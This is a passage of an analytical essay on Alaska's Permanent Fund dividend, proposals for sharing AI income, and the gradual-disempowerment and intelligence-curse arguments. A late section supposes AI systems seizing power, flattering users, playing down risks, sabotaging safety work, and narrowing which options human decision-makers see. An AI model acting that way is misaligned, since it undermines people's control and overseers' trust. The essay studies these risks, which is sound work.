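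A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law entitled residents to the dividend without a yearly vote. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but the court found that it did not exempt the income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". In 2017 the state paid $1,100, when the formula would have given more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

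In 1999 Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators supported using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, which would have reduced dividends, but 83 per cent of voters rejected the idea in an advisory vote (Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*). After Walker cut the dividend, Mike Dunleavy ran for governor in 2018 on a promise to restore the full payment, and won. Walker had dropped out in October, but the dividend was not the only reason, because his lieutenant governor had just resigned in a scandal.

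Dunleavy found the promise difficult to keep. In January 2019 he proposed to pay residents the money withheld since 2016. That summer he vetoed more than $400 million of spending to help balance the budget, including a large part of the state university's funding. The vetoes led to protests and a campaign to remove him. In August he restored some of the vetoed spending and accepted what the Alaska Governor's Office (2019) called an "incomplete" dividend of $1,600.

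The argument has returned every year. In April 2026 a draft budget in the state House included a dividend of about $3,800, which would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. Three Republicans joined the Democratic-led majority to reduce it to $1,500 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000. Senator Bert Stedman said schools were literally falling apart and asked whether people would rather have a school or a large cheque (KTOO, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026).

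That November the Republican Bernadette Wilson ran for governor promising large dividends. She had 29 per cent of the vote on election night, against 49 per cent for the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins (KNBA's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins leads in Alaska governor's race* (2026)). Kreiss-Tomkins won. The result shows that promising a bigger dividend is not enough to win, but not that Alaskans have stopped caring about the dividend, because three Republicans split their party's vote.

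Alaskans defended their dividend with votes, petitions and a lawsuit, but the fund did not depend on anything they could withhold. If every worker in Anchorage had gone on strike in 2016, the fund's shares and buildings around the world would have earned the same income. Alaska had no state income tax for residents to refuse to pay. Someone who left the state in protest left one fewer person to share the dividend, whereas a sharecropper who left a plantation took away labour the planter wanted.

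Voters have kept the dividend for more than forty years, but they have not protected its size. They also want schools and ferries and do not want an income tax. A cut is easy to make and falls hardest on the poor. Cutting each person's dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four 10% of a $40,000 income, but only 1% of a $400,000 income.

The dividend may have given the public some influence over the fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed it, hoped that people who received a yearly payment would stop politicians from wasting the savings. The fund has survived and grown, so he may have been right. But Alaskans could already vote when the dividend began, and a recipient without a vote would have had very little protection in 2016.

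### Who can take the income away

A government could give people who have lost their wages a basic income, shares or free services. These options differ in who controls them.

| | What people get | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant set each year | Money to spend as they like | A majority of legislators, or a governor with a veto |
| Share in a public fund | A claim on payments from the fund, usually one they cannot sell | Anyone with the power to change the fund's rules |
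| Individually owned capital | Shares or property they can keep, sell or pass on | Creditors, tax authorities, swindlers, or the owners themselves by selling |
| Public services | Schooling, health care or transport | Legislators, or officials who let quality decline |

Alaska's dividend works like a yearly grant, although it looks like a share in a public fund, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but gives residents no right to its income. A stronger guarantee would put the payment formula in the constitution too. Alaska would then have had to cut services or raise taxes in 2016, which some people would have preferred and others would have hated.

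Inflation can also reduce the value of a cash grant without any vote. In 2011 Iran began paying households a grant worth 29 per cent of median family income to compensate for higher fuel prices. Prices then rose so quickly that the grant soon lost much of its value (Berman 2018).

Individually owned capital gives people the most independence, because a government usually has to pay compensation when it takes private property. It is also very unequally distributed. In 2024 the richest fifth of American households received about $10,200 each in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth (Keithley, 2026, *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*). An equal distribution may not last. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many needed money at once and sold the vouchers for very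 little.

When Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new regional and village corporations. Shareholders receive dividends and elect the directors, which gives them a say in how the business operates. They generally cannot sell their shares, even if they urgently need money.

Public services protect people from rising prices better than cash does, since a free operation remains free when hospitals become more expensive. But people have to take what the government offers. As long as teachers and nurses provide the services, some of the population can also go on strike, though strikes would matter less if machines took over their work.

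### A fund large enough to live on

Suppose the United States wanted to pay every adult $12,000 a year from a public fund. This is below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is about $16,000. There are roughly 270 million adults, so the payments would cost $3.24 trillion a year. If the fund could pay out 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need:

$$\frac{\$3.24\text{ trillion}}{0.04} = \$81\text{ trillion}$$

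That is $300,000 for each adult. American households have a total net worth of roughly $180 trillion, so the fund would need to be 45 per cent as large as all their wealth. It would be worth about as much as all the shares in American companies. If the government put in $500 billion a year, earned 4 per cent after inflation and paid nothing out, it would need about 51 years to save that much.

Alaska has far more public wealth per person than the rest of the country, but even Alaska could not pay each recipient $12,000. If it spent this year's entire $4 billion withdrawal on dividends, each recipient would get about $6,500, and the state would lose most of the money for its schools and police.

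The government could instead raise the $3.24 trillion each year through taxes. That would take about a tenth of GDP and could start immediately, but recipients would not own the source of their payments and would depend on legislators keeping the tax.

Replacing wages altogether would take a much larger fund. American employees earn about $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits. To match that, a fund paying out 4 per cent a year would need $400 trillion, more than twice everything American households own.

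These sums use today's asset values, however. If machines took over most work, shares in the companies that owned them would be worth far more. A public fund that already owned a third of those shares would grow with them, while a fund that started later would have to buy them at the higher price or take them through taxes. This is a good argument for starting early, although investors who expect the same rise may already have made the shares too expensive, as the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 suggests.

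### Proposals for sharing income from AI

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces and pay its returns directly to them. OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income from AI, according to The Decoder. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* defends the fund by arguing that wealth will increasingly go to people who "own the robots", so more people need to own them.

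A fund invested heavily in AI companies would give the public, and the government that regulates those companies, a financial interest in their profits. A safety rule that cut those profits by a fifth could cut everyone's dividend too. A fund that owned a little of every industry would reduce this conflict of interest, and would do better if the gains from AI went mainly to the businesses that use it.

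The fund would also have to be enormous to matter much to a household. Suppose AI companies are worth $25 trillion and the public owns a tenth of them. At 4 per cent, the fund would pay $100 billion a year, or about $370 per adult.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a more aggressive alternative, a 50 per cent stock tax, according to OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*. If such a tax moved half of those companies' shares into public ownership at their present value, the same calculation would give each adult about $1,850 a year. But the shares would probably lose value as soon as investors expected the tax, and founders might start their next companies abroad. Owners would also challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property.

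In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas grouped by how badly AI might disrupt the job market. For moderate disruption, it included taxes on computing or on the text that AI models generate, which resemble the automation tax. For severe disruption, it included national funds with stakes in AI companies. Waiting for evidence avoids expensive remedies for a problem that may never occur. But if a fund were created only once the evidence was clear, the public would have missed much of the growth in value that makes it worthwhile, and the companies' owners would have more money to oppose it.

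The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that as wages shrink, governments rely more on consumption taxes at first, and later tax AI capital if machines use a growing share of output to build more machines. If people consume 68 of every 100 units of output, a 25 per cent consumption tax raises 17 units. In an economy like Tugan-Baranovsky's, where owners might consume only 20 units and reinvest the rest, it raises 5. Taxing capital would reach the other 80 units, but it would slow the growth meant to fund everyone's income, and capital can move abroad.

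Some proposals would spend the money on preparing people for new jobs. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into, for purposes such as training workers and improving infrastructure. Training is valuable if AI creates work for the people it displaces, but if machines can also do the new jobs, trained workers will need an income as much as untrained ones.

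Congress has already created one form of individually owned capital. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible American child born from 2025 to 2028. The child generally cannot withdraw the money before the year they turn 18. If the account grows by 7 per cent a year, it will hold about $3,400 by then. Families can also add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents added the full amount every year would have more than $170,000 at the same growth rate.

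## Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

A child's investment account and Alaska's dividend both depend on a government that keeps its promises. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) and Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments would have much less reason to do so once AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over economies, states and cultures that no longer need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue more narrowly that states and companies that get their income from AI will stop investing in people. In both accounts, this could happen without an AI rebellion or a military coup.

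### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the premise that today's economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, and that this could change. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has to keep its people reasonably healthy and educated, even if its leaders care nothing for them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

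*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the rest of the argument depends on how well these systems serve people now. The history of cotton supports the objection. Mississippi planters badly needed their workers, so they tried to keep them uneducated and unable to vote. Being needed gives people bargaining power, but it also gives the powerful a reason to control them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that present systems often fail people, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that things could get much worse.

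The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates this with a hammer manufacturer that can buy robots to make the hammers and AI agents to run the office. This can happen even if the owner does not want a world without workers, because a company that insists on having people check every decision may lose to a rival that does not. The change can also start early. If students expect AI to do most accounting by the time they qualify, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then have to buy the AI.

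As people become less necessary, their deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers. AI would also serve harmful aims as efficiently as useful ones. A company that already profits from keeping people on their phones late at night could use AI to make its app much harder to put down.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds that their officers had ordered them to shoot. A government with automated weapons would not face this risk, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. If AI also drafted the laws, they could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help.

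The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which has limited how much they could harm their followers. The Shakers, an American sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

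Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one system weaken the others. Suppose AI companies take over most work, and the government taxes them to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on them. The companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and persuading the public that lower taxes are fair.

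### Comfortable or destitute

Relative disempowerment means that people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose a family's property is worth $500,000 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while total wealth grows by 10 per cent. After thirty years the family has $1.2 million, but its share of total wealth has fallen by 86 per cent. Similarly, England's landed aristocrats lost much of their power to industrialists without becoming poor.

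Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer get necessities. Suppose a household receives $30,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on food, housing and energy. Its income then doubles to $60,000, but AI companies bid so much for land and electricity that the same necessities cost $75,000. The household can no longer afford them, even though GDP may be growing fast and films and games may be almost free.

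Only absolute disempowerment would show up clearly in poverty statistics, but Kulveit and colleagues still count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. That judgement depends partly on values, since some people would happily give up influence for comfort and safety.

They also expect the loss to be effectively permanent, which is harder to establish than the loss itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must have no realistic way of getting their influence back, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. For example, a city that has let AI run its buses for ten years still controls them if it can change the contract.

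### A state that lives on AI

Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. The simple budget in the table shows how the financial reason can weaken. The state's revenue stays at 100 but moves from taxes on work to taxes on companies, nearly all of them AI companies.

| | Before AI | After AI |
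|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on companies | 20 | 80 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers strike or emigrate | 8 | 2 |
| Loss if a company that pays a quarter of company taxes leaves | 5 | 20 |

The workers' threat shrinks to a quarter of its former size, while the company's threat quadruples. The government now depends on a few companies instead of millions of workers.

The same change affects schools. Suppose a year of training costs the state $10,000 and raises a person's lifetime earnings by $40,000. If the state taxes those earnings at 30 per cent, it gets back $12,000, a profit of $2,000. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $10,000, the state gets back only $3,000. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

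Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 company taxes provided an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They say the intelligence curse is taking hold when other states' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

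Ireland is already close to Norway's figure. In 2023 company taxes provided about 27 per cent of its tax revenue, and ten companies paid roughly half of that. Ireland remains a democracy that spends heavily on schools and health care. But its government spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in tax, which fits the bottom row of the table. The indicator can also mislead, because it would rise if voters forced AI companies to pay for better schools.

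Oil income has led to very different results even among dictatorships. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in Dhofar province.

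Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much less threatening. This is reasonable, but it makes their case depend less on taxes than on who staffs the police and the army. A state that got its revenue from AI but still needed human soldiers might treat its people as Oman did.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the comparison with oil states, and urges governments to tax AI before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the evidence by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. A token tax could pay for people's incomes, but it would not make the state need its citizens, and a state that relied on it would move towards the right-hand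 column of the table.

Drago and Laine would prefer developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. That would keep people necessary, but the competition they describe works against it. If a firm can replace an analyst with AI for a fifth of the salary, a tool that only makes the analyst faster will be hard to sell. Governments could subsidise such tools, but they would have to do so while voters still had the influence to demand it.

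### Votes and property

The law can protect people whose labour nobody needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Most retired people do no paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes, and Social Security is the largest programme in the American federal budget. Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because they paid taxes for decades and younger workers expect to become pensioners too. But they show that a group can keep its political influence long after employers stop needing its labour.

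Alaska is another partial counterexample. Its government relies mainly on investment income, but its politicians still have to win elections. However, Alaskans do nearly all the state's work, and the federal constitution protects them.

Property could also protect people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if AI systems earn no wages, all income must go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between them could push those wages down to the cost of running them. If wages stayed above that cost, governments could tax the surplus and give it to people.

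Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects power to end up with a few humans. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a bus driver with no shares would lose influence whether power went to a few humans or to AI.

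Jan Kulveit replied to objections like these in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When he explains that people could lose economic power, critics tell him the state will redistribute income. When he explains that the state could stop responding to citizens, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he explains how culture could change, they return to economics or government. He thinks each answer is sensible alone but ignores that all three systems would rely less on people at the same time. He is right that these defences could fail together, but votes would still be legally binding if voters lost their jobs, so he still needs to explain how elections would stop working.

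People might keep their formal powers while someone else makes the real decisions. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not set them. That change took a civil war and a revolution, so people noticed it happening.

AI could produce a quieter version. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes a model he built with the mathematician Alvin Moon. In the model, people can lose control if AI makes decisions in their place, joins the group that decides, or chooses which options people see. Suppose a city council votes on three budgets that an AI has picked from thousands. The council can vote freely, but it will never pass a budget that raises business taxes if the AI never picks one.

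Elections can also stay free while persuasion becomes very cheap. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's opinions. Suppose a company needs 100,000 more votes to defeat a tax. Offering each voter $500 in benefits would cost $50 million, but if AI can persuade people for $20 each, the company would spend only $2 million. It would still need their votes, but it would no longer have to give them anything they want. The model also implies that a single elite gains from keeping the public evenly divided, because changing a few people's opinions can then change the majority.

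### Rivals who need allies

Persuasion is less reliable when powerful groups try to persuade the same voters of opposite things. In *Polarization by Design*, competition between two elites can reduce or increase polarisation. Competition can also lead elites to offer people concrete benefits, as when American parties competed for Black voters in Chicago. A government trying to break up a large AI company might promise the public a share of the company's profits in return for support.

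Such offers depend on people having something useful to give. Drago and Laine cite a study of how military technology has affected the distribution of power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior class had bronze weapons, and that class ruled. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. If wars come to depend on drones, rulers may again have less use for ordinary people.

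Drago and Laine also worry that a country that shared its AI income with its citizens would fall behind its competitors. Suppose one country reinvests all its AI income and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends part of the money on a basic income and grows by 8 per cent. After thirty years, the first economy will be 73 per cent larger than if it had grown at the slower rate. That is a real disadvantage for the second country, but it might still be able to keep its basic income. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, and Canada still runs its own health service. The pressure to reinvest everything would be much stronger if a small lead in AI gave one country a decisive military advantage.

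Davidson doubts that competition would force the most powerful people to give up their power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so they could agree on limits and use AI to help keep the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because any limit that reduces profit gives somebody a reason to evade it. Even if Davidson is right, an agreement among a few dozen leaders would protect those leaders first.

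### Conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like Kulveit's include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. He thinks they therefore leave out most of politics. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that AI will make people powerless could instead help prevent that outcome, by leading them to organise against it.

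Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the 1810s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He also imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it. Countries would probably follow different paths, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reaction to the prospect of advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how AI develops.

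Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt mainly to explain how AI policing could suppress it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can still resist after losing some of their influence. The table uses a hypothetical influence score that starts at 100. Each year people lose 10 per cent of what they have left. In the second row, resistance wins back 8 per cent of everything lost so far. In the third, people need influence in order to resist, so a public with half its influence left wins back only half that share.

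| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 35 | 12 | Less than 1 |
| Resistance keeps its full strength | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| Resistance weakens as influence falls | 46 | 28 | 10 |

In the second row, influence stops falling at about 44. In the third, it keeps falling towards zero, although the two rows look similar for the first ten years. Stronger resistance, at 20 per cent instead of 8, would make influence settle at 50 even in the third row. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding resistance does not by itself refute the scenario.

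The Hollywood writers won their rules when the studios could not easily make programmes without writers. Workers in that position should probably use their leverage early. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline will be smooth, without giving good reason to expect the public to win.

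### AI systems as the new elite

So far the people who own or govern AI have stayed in charge of it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the argument convincing but warns that things could go wrong earlier and much faster, especially if developers fail to make very capable AI safe on the first attempt. If an AI system took power for itself, owning shares in it would not give anyone control over it. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not come first, and adds that the gradual process makes coups more likely.

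AI systems could also gain power without trying to seize it. Davidson describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, whose products flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Users come to think it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own aims. People who object use less AI and fall behind, so humanity's share of the economy keeps shrinking.

Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly untrustworthy for long enough to disempower people gradually. He expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on the problem, and argues that these would either solve it or deliberately sabotage the effort, which would be a much more familiar danger. Kulveit replies that even obedient AI may not serve citizens. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, and may serve the interests of those institutions instead. A tax agency's AI, for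 example, could follow every instruction perfectly and still make the agency much harder to challenge.

### Evidence for and against

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure how AI affects individual users. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for important personal decisions, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some users also treated Claude as an authority over them. In the user feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, but the cause is uncertain. The study provides little evidence about political power, since someone who lets AI write a message to a partner can still strike or vote.

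The larger claims make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will make most people's work unnecessary | Wages and hiring hold up for years after AI can do most tasks |
| States serve people mainly because they need them | States with large AI revenues and automated armies keep free elections and good schools for decades |
| Losses in one system weaken the others | Countries where wages fall furthest respond with more redistribution and stronger political rights |
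| Lost influence is permanent | People regain influence without becoming economically necessary again |

Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring junior staff before they dismissed senior ones. Employment has fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, which fits this prediction, but AI may not be the main cause, and unemployment is still low.

The claim about states is the hardest to test in time, because no country yet has both large AI revenues and an automated army. Boudreaux suggests watching for earlier signs, such as how often people overrule an AI's recommendation and how long they have to decide. A falling rate of overruling could also mean that the recommendations have improved, so researchers would need to plant some bad ones and measure what share people catch. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions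 AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, but tax codes had been growing longer and harder to understand for decades before AI could write text.
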